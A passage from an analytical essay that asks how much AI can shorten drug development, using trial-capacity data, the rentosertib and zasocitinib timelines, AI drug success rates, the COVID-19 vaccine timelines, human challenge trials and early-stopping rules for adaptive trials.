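Formation Bio is built on the idea that trials hold back new medicines more than discovery does. *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the company buys three or four promising drugs a year, runs the trials itself with the help of AI, and sells the drugs that succeed. The company claims to cut the length of a trial by as much as half by speeding up patient recruitment, regulatory filings and other administrative work. It does not try to shorten the period in which patients receive the drug.

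Whether a saving of half is possible depends on how long that period is. Suppose the sites for the bone trial take eight months to open. With the weaker drug, the trial lasts about 6.4 years. If AI removed the start-up time and all 10,000 people joined on the same day, the trial would still last 4.7 years, a saving of about a quarter. With the drug that halves fractures, the same changes would cut the trial from 26 months to seven. A saving of half is therefore plausible for short trials and for drugs with large effects, but impossible when most of a trial is spent waiting for events.

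Formation Bio has sold one drug to Sanofi in a deal worth €545 million, and it held a minority stake in another that Eli Lilly bought for just under $2 billion. These sales are weak evidence that it runs trials faster, because buyers pay mainly for a drug's prospects, and Formation Bio may have chosen promising drugs. Comparing the start and finish dates of its trials with those of similar trials by other companies would provide better evidence.

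### More drugs for the same patients

If AI multiplies the number of candidate drugs, they will compete for patients, investigators and money, which are already scarce. *From matching to facilitation* counts more than 2,000 cancer drugs in clinical development that are competing for patients. In the Tufts survey, 11 to 15 per cent of the sites that never opened had too many competing studies to do so. LUNGevity's lung cancer paper, *The Distribution of NSCLC Early Phase Clinical Trial Sites* (2026), lists overburdened American sites among the reasons sponsors run trials abroad.

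AACI's surveys show what happened at cancer centres as the number of trials increased. *North American Cancer Center Clinical Research Capacity and Benchmarking* describes the 2023 survey, in which 60 of 99 centres reported on their work in 2022.

| Median cancer centre | 2018 survey | 2023 survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget of the trials office | $8.2 million | $11.5 million | +40% |
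| Full-time staff or equivalent | 104 | 150 | +44% |
| Active treatment trials | 280 | 384 | +37% |
| Patients enrolled in treatment trials | 531 | 479 | −10% |
| Patients per active trial (calculated) | 1.9 | 1.2 | −34% |

The centres spent more, hired more people and ran more trials, but enrolled fewer patients. By the end, a typical centre enrolled little more than one patient per trial. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a study at MD Anderson, a large cancer centre in Texas, that defined slow enrollment as fewer than two participants a year. The pandemic may have lowered the 2022 figures. Sponsors have also moved towards rarer cancers, so each trial has fewer eligible patients. But each new trial needs its own contract, budget and training even if nobody enrolls, so opening more trials can use up staff time without testing drugs faster.

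AI would help if it took over enough of that fixed work to let the same staff run more trials, or if companies used it to decide which drugs not to test. It can do less about money, because late-stage trials stay expensive even when software makes a drug cheap to design. Sponsors' budgets also would not grow in proportion to the number of candidates.

Those who think capacity can grow reply that most patients never get the chance to join a trial. If 70 per cent are willing and 5 per cent join, enrollment could in theory rise fourteenfold, although many willing patients wouldn't meet the criteria. HHS proposes bringing trials into ordinary clinics and reducing participants' costs and tax bills. ASPE's *Empowering Patients through Clinical Trials* (2025), a brief from the HHS policy office, also describes those costs as a barrier to joining and staying in a trial, and discusses compensation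 as a remedy. Pay should help people who can't afford the travel or time off work, but it would do little for someone whose hospital offers no trials.

Simpler protocols could increase trial capacity without any new patients or sites. Nearly a third of procedures may not affect a trial's results, and if sponsors dropped many of them, each nurse could look after more participants. The Institute for Progress proposes going further, with a permanent American version of RECOVERY, a British trial that tested COVID-19 treatments cheaply in ordinary hospitals. It argues that researchers don't pursue some questions when a large trial costs $100 million.

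These changes could make room for many more trials in common diseases such as osteoporosis, but in rare diseases the number of patients limits how much they can help. Suppose 2,000 people a year develop a cancer with a particular mutation, 5 per cent of them join trials, and each new drug needs 200 participants. Testing ten drugs would take 20 years. If half of the patients joined, it would take two years, but if AI then supplied a hundred drugs for the same mutation, testing them all would again take 20 years.

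## Have drugs designed with AI reached patients any sooner?

No drug discovered with AI had reached patients by mid-2026, according to Scientific Computing World's *Why the AI drug revolution hasn’t delivered*. Two of the most advanced candidates, rentosertib for a lung disease and zasocitinib for psoriasis, still had no approval in early December. AI seems to have saved more than a year before the first person took rentosertib, but both drugs have since spent about five years or more in human testing.

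### Rentosertib

Insilico Medicine, an AI drug discovery company, developed rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs and makes breathing steadily harder. The company used one AI program to search biological data from scarred tissue and identify a candidate target, a protein called TNIK, and another to generate molecules to fit a pocket in that protein. Because AI contributed to both steps, rentosertib is a better test of what AI can do for drug discovery than a drug aimed at a familiar target.

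Insilico took about 18 months to get from the target to a drug candidate, according to its own paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives the usual time as three to five years. Insilico therefore saved between 1.5 and 3.5 years, or 10 to 23 per cent of the illustrative 15-year path. Other AI projects may have saved less, since companies tend to publicise their quickest projects.

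People first took the drug in 2021, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, so the search for a target must have begun by mid-2020. One Phase 1 trial tested safety in 78 healthy volunteers, and a separate one in China gave similar results. Phase 2a, a small first stage of Phase 2, began in 2023. Researchers in China randomly assigned 71 patients to four groups of about equal size, which took a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*.

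The trial mainly tested safety, but doctors also measured forced vital capacity, the most air a patient can breathe out after a full breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that it rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients taking 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in those on the placebo. The 119 mL difference is promising because a change of about 80 mL is enough to matter to patients.

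Each group had only about 18 people. If, for illustration, individual changes had a standard deviation of 200 mL, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the groups would run from just below zero to about 250 mL. With 160 people per group and the same variation, the margin of error would fall from 131 mL to 44 mL. Twelve weeks is also a short time to study a disease that worsens over years.

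Insilico reported the main Phase 2a results in November 2024, according to the blogger amyfrancis97. It announced the start of Phase 3 on 7 July 2026 (Insilico Medicine, *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, 2026), and a later release reported the first dose on 9 September (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The gap between the Phase 2a results and the first Phase 3 patient was therefore 22 months, longer than the 18 months Insilico took to get from a target to a candidate. Insilico probably needed some of that time to plan the trial and raise money, and it listed its shares in Hong Kong in 2025. Even so, the gap offset much of the time AI had saved.

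*Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026) reports that the Phase 3 trial will enroll 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat each for 52 weeks. It will measure how fast their lung capacity declines over the year. If enrollment takes a year, and analysis, application and review take another 18 months, approval would come in early 2030. That would be eight to nine years after the first human dose, which is normal for a successful drug. The first approval would presumably be in China, since all the centres are there.

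### Zasocitinib

Nimbus Therapeutics designed zasocitinib with the software company Schrödinger, then sold the drug to Takeda, a Japanese company, for $4 billion (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). Schrödinger's programs mainly use physics to calculate how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein, though people often count zasocitinib as an AI-designed drug. It blocks the protein TYK2, as does Sotyktu, which Bristol Myers Squibb launched in 2022. Software helped chemists make a better molecule for a target that people had already chosen, and it is hard to say how much time that saved.

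Zasocitinib appears to be better than Sotyktu. In a head-to-head Phase 3 trial, 36.5 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9 per cent on Sotyktu, according to the trial's lead investigator (Stein Gold, 2026, *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*). A trial with about 145 patients would have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large.

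Takeda's Phase 3 results cover nearly 3,000 patients, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Regulators also need evidence about rarer harms and the effects of longer use.

The FDA has given zasocitinib's application a priority review and expects to decide in mid-March 2027. Patients were taking the drug in a Phase 2 trial in 2021, so human testing and review will have lasted more than five years by the time of the decision. If the FDA approves it, people with psoriasis will have a more effective tablet more than four years after Sotyktu became available.

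| | Rentosertib | Zasocitinib |
|---|---|---|
| Role of software | Proposed the target and designed the molecule | Helped design a molecule for a known target |
| Target to candidate | About 18 months | Unclear |
| Time saved before human testing | 1.5 to 3.5 years | Unclear |
| First human dose | 2021 | 2021 or earlier |
| Phase 3 | First dose reported September 2026 | Head-to-head result June 2026 |
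| Approval | About 2030, if the trial succeeds | FDA decision due mid-March 2027 |
| Human testing and review | About 5 years so far, 8 to 9 by approval | More than 5 years by the decision |

### What large drug companies report

Large companies can compare many projects, which gives a broader picture than two drugs. In November 2026, scientists at seven of them told Reuters that AI had cut the time it takes to produce new molecules and move them into human trials by as much as half (Reuters, *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says*, in Ya Libnan, 2026).

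Novartis said its average time from the start of a project to a candidate had fallen from three years to between 18 months and two years, a saving of 12 to 18 months. That is close to rentosertib's pace, although Novartis and rentosertib's developer may start counting at different points. Novo Nordisk said it now needs about three rounds of designing, making and testing molecules instead of eight, and that each round takes four weeks instead of eight. If the rounds run one after another, the total falls from 64 weeks to about 12, a saving of about a year. Sanofi was more cautious, expecting AI to shorten early discovery by 20 to 25 per cent within two years and perhaps by half within five.

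These are the companies' own figures, and none comes from comparing similar projects with and without AI. Novartis, for example, may have changed the kinds of drugs it works on. But a saving of about a year is plausible, and would bring a drug to patients about 7 per cent sooner on the 15-year path.

Sanofi also said that an AI-based method had saved at least a year of human testing for lunsekimig, an asthma treatment, by letting the company skip a dose-selection study. However, if the method picked the wrong dose, Sanofi may not find out until a later, larger trial.

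The number of AI-enabled drugs in human trials is growing slowly. In March 2026, researchers counted 129, up from about 117 eight months earlier, and most were still in early development. Waqas Haque, a cancer doctor who helped compile the list, told Reuters that he expects the number to rise sharply over the next three years. He does not expect the drugs to win approval any faster, because trials and regulators will still hold them up.

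### Do drugs designed with AI fail less often?

Slightly more than one in ten ordinary drugs that enter human trials succeed. Chancellor puts the rate lower, at 6.7 per cent. Using AI to raise that rate might matter more than saving a year in the laboratory.

Some drugs found with AI have already failed in trials. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control muscles. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the drug did not get past an early trial. BenevolentAI, Recursion and Exscientia, three prominent AI drug companies, have had programmes fail in Phase 2. *AI‐Driven Synthesis in Medicinal Chemistry* attributes the Phase 2 failures to weak effects and problems with how the body handled the drugs, which the models had not predicted.

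The most widely quoted success rates come from the consultancy BCG. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that 75 AI-discovered molecules had entered trials since 2015, and that 67 were still in trials in 2023. Nearly 90 per cent of those that finished Phase 1 succeeded, compared with 40 to 65 per cent of drugs historically. The Phase 2 success rate was about 40 per cent, close to BCG's historical average.

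Few of the 75 molecules had finished either phase, so the success rates rest on about two dozen molecules (Santoro, 2026). In Phase 1, 21 of 24 succeeded, and in Phase 2, 4 of 10 did. Four successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent. At the 28 per cent Phase 2 success rate that Chancellor found, a group of ten ordinary drugs would have four or more successes about 30 per cent of the time. The Phase 2 result is therefore too uncertain to show whether AI helps, hurts or makes no difference.

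Chance is a less likely explanation for the Phase 1 result. If the true success rate were 65 per cent, the top of the historical range, only about one in 75 groups of 24 drugs would have 21 or more successes. But AI companies may have chosen easier problems. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Andreas Bender, a specialist in computational drug discovery, and his colleagues, who argue that most AI programmes use familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. A start-up with only one drug also has a strong incentive to continue to Phase 2 after a mediocre Phase 1.

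Still, there is good reason to expect AI to help more in Phase 1 than in Phase 2. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, while Phase 2 tests whether acting on its target helps patients. AI could therefore design an excellent molecule that fails in Phase 2 because acting on its target doesn't help patients.

If AI raised the Phase 1 success rate from Chancellor's 47 per cent to 88 per cent and later rates stayed the same, approvals would rise from 6.7 to 12.5 for every 100 drugs entering trials. They would rise much less if many of the extra drugs that passed Phase 1 failed in Phase 2. The record provides little evidence about current AI, because BCG's data end in 2023 and drugs designed with the latest models have not had time to finish Phase 2.

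### Where fewer failures would help most

Bender and colleagues analyzed where improvements in speed, cost or success would most help drug development (*Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, August 2026). Shaywitz, a co-author, writes in *AI in Drug R&D* (2026) that higher success rates in human trials, especially around Phase 2, would help most. Yet much AI work goes into finding molecules that bind to a target, because researchers have plenty of data for that task.

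Chancellor's success rates and the average length of each phase in 2011–2020 show why Phase 2 matters so much. The last column of the table below is the total time that all 100 drugs, including the failures, spend in trials, divided by the number of approvals. This calculation assumes that failed drugs take as long in each phase as successful ones.

| Change (illustrative) | Approvals per 100 drugs entering Phase 1 | Years of trials per approval |
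|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 66 |
| Research takes half as long | 6.7 | 66 |
| Phase 1 success rises from 47 to 57 per cent | 8.1 | 60 |
| Phase 2 success rises from 28 to 38 per cent | 9.1 | 50 |
| Phase 3 success rises from 55 to 65 per cent | 7.9 | 56 |

Raising the success rate by ten percentage points helps most in Phase 2, because the rate is lowest there and the same increase is proportionally larger. It also makes better use of the time and money already spent on Phase 1.

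None of these changes shortens a trial, but fewer failures mean that more trials lead to a treatment. If 1,000 drugs could be tested at once, the rise in Phase 2 success would increase approvals from about 15 a year to 20. Faster research would get each drug to Phase 1 sooner, but it would not increase the number of drugs that could be tested with the same trial capacity.

A higher success rate does not always mean more treatments, however. If a model identified half of the drugs that would fail in Phase 2 and companies dropped them beforehand, the Phase 2 success rate would rise from 28 to 44 per cent, but the number of approvals would stay the same. Patients would benefit only if companies used the money and trial places they had saved to test other drugs. If the model also rejected some drugs that would have worked, patients could end up with fewer treatments.

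Lack of effect causes 50 to 60 per cent of Phase 2 failures, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*. A drug may have no effect because, for example, its target plays no part in the disease or too little of the drug reaches the right tissue. deepphenotype's *Sources & Evidence* recounts that AstraZeneca reviewed its projects from 2005 to 2010 and found recurring problems with targets, drug exposure and the choice of patients. The company's success rate rose after it began checking for those problems systematically. This suggests that better choices can reduce failures, although other changes at the company may have contributed.

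Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, argues that AI has made most of its visible progress in designing molecules and much less in finding the mechanisms that cause disease. She estimates, as Shaywitz reports, that 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs, accounted for about a quarter of drug-target pairings in the 2024 pipeline. A better molecule for one of those targets can still help patients, as zasocitinib may, but it does little for people whose disease has no good target yet.

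### Why the models need results from people

AI improves fastest when feedback is quick, inexpensive and reliable. Software developers can test a program within seconds, and chemists can often quickly measure how tightly a molecule binds, but finding out whether a drug helps patients may take years. Novo Nordisk's chemists could complete about 47 of their four-week design rounds in the 3.6 years an average Phase 2 trial takes.

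There are also far more data on molecules than on whether drugs work in patients. Public databases list more than a million molecules known to act on a biological target, according to Shaywitz, while Chancellor's ten years of industry records cover only 10,954 development programmes. Each programme can produce detailed measurements from hundreds of patients, but it provides only one result on whether that drug worked in that disease.

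Experiments on cells and animals can fill this gap only if their results predict what happens in people. Suppose a model learns from thousands of experiments that blocking a protein reduces scarring in lung cells. If scarring in patients has a different cause, a million more such experiments would make the model's prediction more precise but no more accurate. Researchers need results from people to discover that the cause is different.

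Koller favours AI models of particular diseases, based on measurements of how human biology responds when researchers change something. She does not think AI needs a complete model of human biology. Shaywitz adds that a model can be useful even when nobody understands why its predictions work, if they reliably match what later happens to patients. Both approaches reduce the amount of human data needed, but they still require some.

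Data is scarce partly because drug companies keep much of their trial data to themselves. Novo Nordisk and Sanofi told Reuters that they don't give their proprietary data to leading AI companies for training. Matt Truppo, Sanofi's head of AI strategy for research, said that models break down quickly without suitable data, and he expects it may take time to extend the gains beyond the diseases for which Sanofi has the most data.

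Companies have reasons not to pool their results. A company that develops a new drug can patent it and keep much of the profit, but a better method for predicting which drugs will work may also help its competitors. Shaywitz suggests that disease foundations, public funders and groups of companies could jointly fund such work. Researchers would still have to reconcile results from trials that measured different things in different patients.

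Insilico could not have learned even from a pooled archive what a year of blocking the protein TNIK does to people with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF). The company can learn more from its trials than whether the drug works. In Phase 2a, for example, it also found that blood levels of several proteins linked to scarring had fallen. But the first patients in Phase 3 will not complete a year of treatment until September 2027.

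## What made the first COVID-19 vaccines so fast?

The FDA authorised the first two COVID-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus. Moderna, an American biotechnology company, settled on its vaccine's design in two days. Testing in people took most of the remaining time, and it went quickly mainly because so many people were catching the disease.

Both products are mRNA vaccines. mRNA is a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. These vaccines get the body's cells to make the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. The immune system then learns to recognise that protein.

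The dates below for Moderna come mainly from BioPharma Dive and the fact-checking site Gigafact. Those for Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech come from the Associated Press's *Key events in development of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine* (2020) and DCAT Value Chain Insights' *The Path Behind Pfizer’s and BioNTech’s COVID-19 Vaccine*.

| Step in 2020 | Moderna | Pfizer–BioNTech |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists publish the sequence | 11 January | 11 January |
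| Design ready | 13 January | Four candidates by late April |
| First human dose | 16 March | 29 April |
| Phase 3 starts | 27 July | 27 July |
| FDA asks for two months of follow-up | 6 October | 6 October |
| First efficacy result | Mid-November | 9 November, from 94 cases |
| Cases in the final analysis | 196 | 170 |
| Company applies to the FDA | 30 November | Late November |
| FDA authorises emergency use | 18 December | 11 December |

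Moderna's vaccine took 342 days from the start of design to FDA authorization. Design took 2 days, so if an AI had done it in a second, Americans would have had the vaccine 2 days sooner. Making the first batch for trials took 25 days, and another 38 passed before the first volunteer received a dose. Human testing then took 259 days, 76 per cent of the total, and the FDA's review took 18.

Emergency authorisation lets people use an unapproved product in a declared emergency if the FDA judges that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA gave Pfizer's vaccine full approval in August 2021, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, 19 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

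### What other sponsors could repeat

Moderna needed only two days to design its vaccine because researchers had already done the hard parts. The company had tried the same kind of vaccine against Zika, a strain of bird flu and three other viruses, as *The 2020 Pandemic* describes. Researchers also knew that adding two units of proline, a building block of proteins, would hold the spike protein in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell (*An Appraisal of the Current Scenario in Vaccine Research for COVID-19*). The design team therefore needed the virus's published genetic sequence but no sample of the virus.

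Amodei thinks mRNA vaccines and other discoveries could have come sooner, and he blames part of the delay on a lack of scientific support. On that view, AI would help most before an emergency, by preparing methods that researchers can adapt quickly. Makers of other mRNA vaccines can reuse this groundwork, but the maker of the bone tablet could reuse much less because each new tablet contains a new substance that may be toxic in its own way.

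The companies also overlapped their trials. Moderna started Phase 2 in late May, about when the first Phase 1 results arrived, and Phase 3 two months later. Pfizer and BioNTech tested four candidates at once, chose one in July and moved straight into a large combined Phase 2 and 3 trial. These vaccines therefore lost very little time to the gaps between phases, which normally add 17 to 20 months to a drug's development.

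Any sponsor could overlap phases, but it would have to pay for the large trial before knowing the result of the small one. At Chancellor's success rates, 72 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 2 fail it. If a Phase 3 trial costs $500 million, the low end of Teslo's range for osteoporosis, starting all 100 early would spend $36 billion on drugs that fail Phase 2. That is about $1.3 billion for each drug that passes, though sponsors could save part of it by stopping the failed drugs' trials quickly. The vaccine makers took a smaller risk because blood tests showed within weeks whether a vaccine was producing antibodies.

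Vaccine makers usually wait for full approval before producing doses for the public, but in 2020 they started while the trials were still running. The US government put nearly $2.5 billion into developing, making and buying Moderna's vaccine, according to BioPharma Dive. Pfizer turned down federal research money, Deccan Herald reports, and paid for its own factories, although in July the government agreed to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion. The FDA authorised the two vaccines a week apart, which suggests that Pfizer could manage without federal research money, though Moderna, a far smaller company, probably could not.

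Early manufacturing meant that doses were ready by the authorisation date, though it did not bring that date forward. But according to the Project Management Institute's *Most Influential Projects 2021*, problems with raw materials made Pfizer halve its forecast for the end of 2020 to 50 million doses, enough for 25 million people at two doses each.

The FDA's review took about three weeks for Pfizer's vaccine and less for Moderna's, compared with about a year for a typical drug. The agency could review a few urgent products this quickly, but it could not prioritize every application.

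### What depended on the disease

Pfizer's Phase 3 trial enrolled 37,706 people in its first 74 days, or about 500 a day. At that pace, the trial of the bone tablet would have enrolled its 10,000 participants in three weeks instead of two years. The vaccine trial recruited quickly because, unlike a trial in a rare cancer, it could accept almost any healthy adult and offered volunteers a chance of protection from a disease that was disrupting their lives.

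The trial also went faster because governments had failed to control the virus and infection rates were high. Participants on the placebo developed COVID-19 at a rate of about 7 per cent a year, and people usually fall ill within days of catching the virus. Once the vaccine had had time to work, researchers had to watch each participant for only six or seven weeks on average to reach the final 170 cases. If the disease had affected one person in 200 each year, as hip fractures did in the earlier example, the same trial would have needed almost two years of observation.

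Both vaccines also worked extremely well. *Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials* reports 162 cases in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group in Pfizer's trial, and 185 and 11 in Moderna's. These figures give an efficacy of about 95 per cent for Pfizer's vaccine and 94 per cent for Moderna's.

The infection rate mattered more to the speed of these vaccines than their large effect, although Amodei cites them as an example of a large effect speeding up approval. Pfizer had to show that its vaccine prevented more than 30 per cent of cases, which is harder than showing that it had any effect. By the event formula, adapted to that requirement, a vaccine that prevented only half of cases would have needed about 400 cases instead of 170. At the infection rate in Pfizer's trial, the extra cases would have taken about another month to occur. A weaker vaccine would also have been a harder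 decision for the FDA, but the trial would still have been very short.

### Would two months have been enough?

Amodei writes that the vaccines took nine months to approve and "arguably should have been approved in ~2 months". He doesn't say when the period begins, but nine months matches the time from Moderna's first human dose to the authorisation of its vaccine. Approval two months after that dose would have come in mid-May 2020, before Moderna had announced its Phase 1 results. If the two months began when the virus's genetic sequence was published, approval would have come before the first human dose.

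Dropping the FDA's safety rule would not have saved seven months. The FDA asked for a median of two months of follow-up after the last dose, so at least half of the participants had to be followed for that long. Participants completed most of this follow-up while the cases were accumulating. Pfizer applied within two weeks of its first efficacy result, once it had reached the safety milestone. The rule may have delayed the application by a few more weeks, because Pfizer's chief executive had already pushed back the schedule in late October, fearing that the results would not convince regulators.

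Still, meeting the rule would take any company more than two months. Pfizer's two doses were three weeks apart, so dosing and follow-up would take 82 days even if every participant got the first injection on the same day.

To finish within two months, the FDA would have had to judge the vaccines without a normal Phase 3 trial. It could have relied on antibody levels, but in 2020 nobody knew what level protected people. A regulator would also have been badly wrong to assume that all mRNA vaccines were about equally good. CureVac's mRNA vaccine reached an efficacy of only 48.2 per cent, according to *Viral vector and nucleic acid vaccines against COVID-19*, although the comparison with Pfizer and Moderna is not exact because CureVac tested its vaccine later, when new variants were spreading.

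### Infecting volunteers on purpose

A human challenge trial could have replaced the wait for natural infections. In such a trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and then deliberately expose them all to the virus, so they need far fewer people (Health Research Authority, *Reviewing the world's first COVID-19 challenge study*, 2021). Early in the pandemic, *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* proposed doing this with healthy people aged 20 to 45. Researchers would first have to find a dose of virus that infected most unvaccinated volunteers without making them unusually ill.

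Britain carried out that first step, but too late to affect the first vaccines. The government reached an agreement with hVIVO, a company that runs challenge studies, in October 2020, according to FDAnews' *UK to Start World's First COVID-19 Human Challenge Trial*. Ethics approval came in February 2021, the same week the country reached its target of offering 15 million people a first vaccine dose, according to the Royal Free London hospital trust.

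In *Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge*, Killingley, Mann and colleagues describe how doctors put drops containing a small dose of virus into the noses of 36 volunteers aged 18 to 29, who then stayed in isolation rooms for at least 14 days. The team began with three people, then added seven, and planned to give all ten an antiviral drug as soon as tests confirmed an infection. It stopped this precaution after a safety review. Of the 34 volunteers who had no antibodies beforehand, 18 (53 per cent) became infected. Sixteen of them had mild or moderate symptoms, and none became seriously ill, but five still had a disturbed sense of smell after six months.

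The study did not test a vaccine, but its infection rate makes it possible to estimate what a vaccine trial could have shown. Suppose 20 people receive a vaccine that prevents 95 per cent of infections and 20 receive a placebo. About 11 people in the placebo group would become infected, compared with one or none in the vaccine group, and the trial would have about a 95 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. A vaccine about as weak as CureVac's would need roughly 70 people in each group. (Pfizer's 95 per cent referred to illness, so its protection against infection may have been lower.)

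Such a trial could take six weeks, with three weeks between doses, one for immunity to develop and two in isolation. That would leave less than three weeks of Amodei's two months for choosing the vaccine dose, analysing the results and reviewing them. The researchers would also need to know the right dose of virus before starting.

The British team exposed its first volunteer to the virus almost five months after the agreement and took another four months to expose all 36, according to the dates in *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study*. If someone had commissioned the same study on the day Moderna finished designing its vaccine, the last volunteer would have been exposed around the end of September 2020, two months after phase 3 began. A more urgent programme could have moved much faster, especially since the first dose of virus the British team tried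 infected enough people. But it would have meant infecting volunteers in early 2020, when doctors knew little about the disease and had no proven treatment.

A challenge trial would also have left large gaps in the evidence. Researchers could not ethically have infected older people, who were most likely to die of COVID-19. A trial designed to cause only mild illness cannot show directly that a vaccine prevents deaths. If none of the 20 vaccinated volunteers had a particular side effect, researchers could rule out only rates above about 15 per cent, using the rule of three.

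Challenge trials are rarely enough for approval on their own, although there are precedents, according to *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies*. They are more useful for eliminating weak candidates early. In one dengue study, researchers infected volunteers, and those who had received an experimental vaccine had worse symptoms than those who had not. A trial with forty people can be enough to detect this kind of harm before thousands receive the vaccine.

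### The case for waiting

Before any results were known, FDA vaccine officials Krause and Gruber (2020) defended the two-month rule in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. They explain that side effects plausibly caused by vaccines generally begin within six weeks, so two months gives doctors time to notice and assess them. The first antibodies also peak within two to four weeks, so a very short trial might make brief protection look longer-lasting than it is. For full approval, the FDA generally requires at least six months of safety follow-up. Some of its outside advisers thought two months was too short even in an emergency, according to slides from the FDA (2020).

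Delay also meant more deaths, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2020) put at 10,000 a day worldwide in December 2020. He weighed this against the risk that more people would refuse a rushed vaccine, when polls already found that 16 to 40 per cent of Americans planned to refuse a tested one. The daily death toll overstates how many lives earlier authorisation alone could have saved, because Pfizer expected to have only enough doses for 25 million people by the end of the year. Authorisation in May would have saved many lives only if factories had also started much earlier.

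Some harms became known only after mass vaccination began. Doctors reported severe allergic reactions within days. In 2021 they found that mRNA vaccines could cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mostly in teenage boys and young men. In the age group at highest risk, roughly one in 10,000 developed it after the second dose. At that rate, if a trial vaccinated 1,000 young men, there would be about a 90 per cent chance that none of them would develop it.

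The actual trials also missed these rare harms, so they are a weaker argument against a two-month schedule than they first appear. Following the same participants for longer would not have helped much, since the reactions usually began within days of a dose. Finding them took millions of vaccinations and good monitoring. Trial size matters more for detecting somewhat more common harms. If only 300 people had received the vaccine before authorisation, the trial could have missed a harm affecting one in 100, and vaccinating 100 million people would then have caused a million cases. With 20,000 people vaccinated in the trial, the equivalent figure is about 15,000 cases.

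Authorisation also makes it harder to learn about a vaccine afterwards. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* points out that once participants in the placebo group receive the vaccine, researchers lose the long-term comparison. Authorising a vaccine after two months would have ended that comparison sooner.

The companies might have saved about eight weeks without giving up a large trial or its follow-up. Moderna had its first Phase 1 results in late May but did not begin Phase 3 until 27 July. If it had started on 1 June, with enough doses and sites ready and infections occurring at the same pace, the FDA could have authorised the vaccine in late October.

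## How much time can adaptive trials save?

An adaptive trial can change course as data accumulate, under rules the sponsor sets in advance. A planned early look at the results would shorten a trial like the bone tablet's by about a tenth on average, and by more if the drug works better than the sponsor expected. Combining Phases 2 and 3 could save a year or more by removing the wait between them. Platform trials reduce the number of patients needed the most, but they do more to increase the number of drugs tested than to shorten the wait for any one drug.

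### Looking at the results early

Suppose the sponsor of the bone tablet plans for a hazard ratio of 0.7, so the trial needs 331 fractures. If the tablet is clearly working after 170, waiting for the rest seems wasteful. But too many useless drugs would pass if sponsors checked the results regularly and stopped as soon as they reached the usual threshold, a z value of 1.96, which means the result is 1.96 standard errors away from no effect.

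If the tablet is useless, the gap between the two groups grows and shrinks by chance as fractures occur. At any single look, the gap has a 5 per cent chance of being wide enough to seem significant in one direction or the other. Each extra look adds another chance of a false alarm, and a sponsor who stops at the first significant result won't see the gap close again. The risk of a false alarm rises to 8 per cent with two evenly spaced looks, 14 per cent with five and 19 per cent with ten. Half of these false alarms favour the drug. In the earlier example of 1,000 drugs, about 22 of the 900 useless ones passed a single trial, but about 64 would pass with five unplanned looks.

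Stopping boundaries prevent this by requiring stronger evidence at the early looks. The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a widely used version in 1979. For a trial with one look halfway, their method sets a limit for the test statistic of 2.80 at that look and 1.98 at the end. A useless drug has only a 0.5 per cent chance of crossing the first limit, and the overall risk of a false positive stays at 5 per cent. Because the final limit is barely higher than the 1.96 used without an early look, the trial needs only 333 fractures instead of 331 to keep its 90 per cent power.

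If the true hazard ratio is 0.7, the expected z value at the end of the trial is 3.25. The expected value grows with the square root of the number of fractures, so halfway through the trial it is 3.25/√2, or 2.30. The actual z value varies around that with a standard deviation of 1, so it has about a 31 per cent chance of crossing the limit of 2.80, which is half a standard deviation higher. The average number of fractures is therefore (0.69 × 333) + (0.31 × 167), or about 282, which is 15 per cent fewer than 331.

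The saving in time is smaller. With 5,000 people joining each year, the first half of the fractures take two years to occur, because people are still enrolling, and the second half take one more year. Stopping early saves that year in 31 per cent of trials, so the average saving is three and a half months, or 10 per cent of the trial's length.

The sponsor gains more if the drug works better than it assumed. The table shows what happens to the same trial, planned for a ratio of 0.7, when the true ratio is different.

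| True hazard ratio (illustrative) | Chance of stopping halfway | Length if the trial runs to the end | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9% | 2.9 years | 2.8 years |
| 0.7 | 31% | 3.0 years | 2.7 years |
| 0.6 | 69% | 3.1 years | 2.4 years |
| 0.5 | 95% | 3.2 years | 2.2 years |

If AI produces much stronger drugs, as Amodei expects, early looks at trial results would let sponsors end trials sooner without guessing in advance how strong each drug is.

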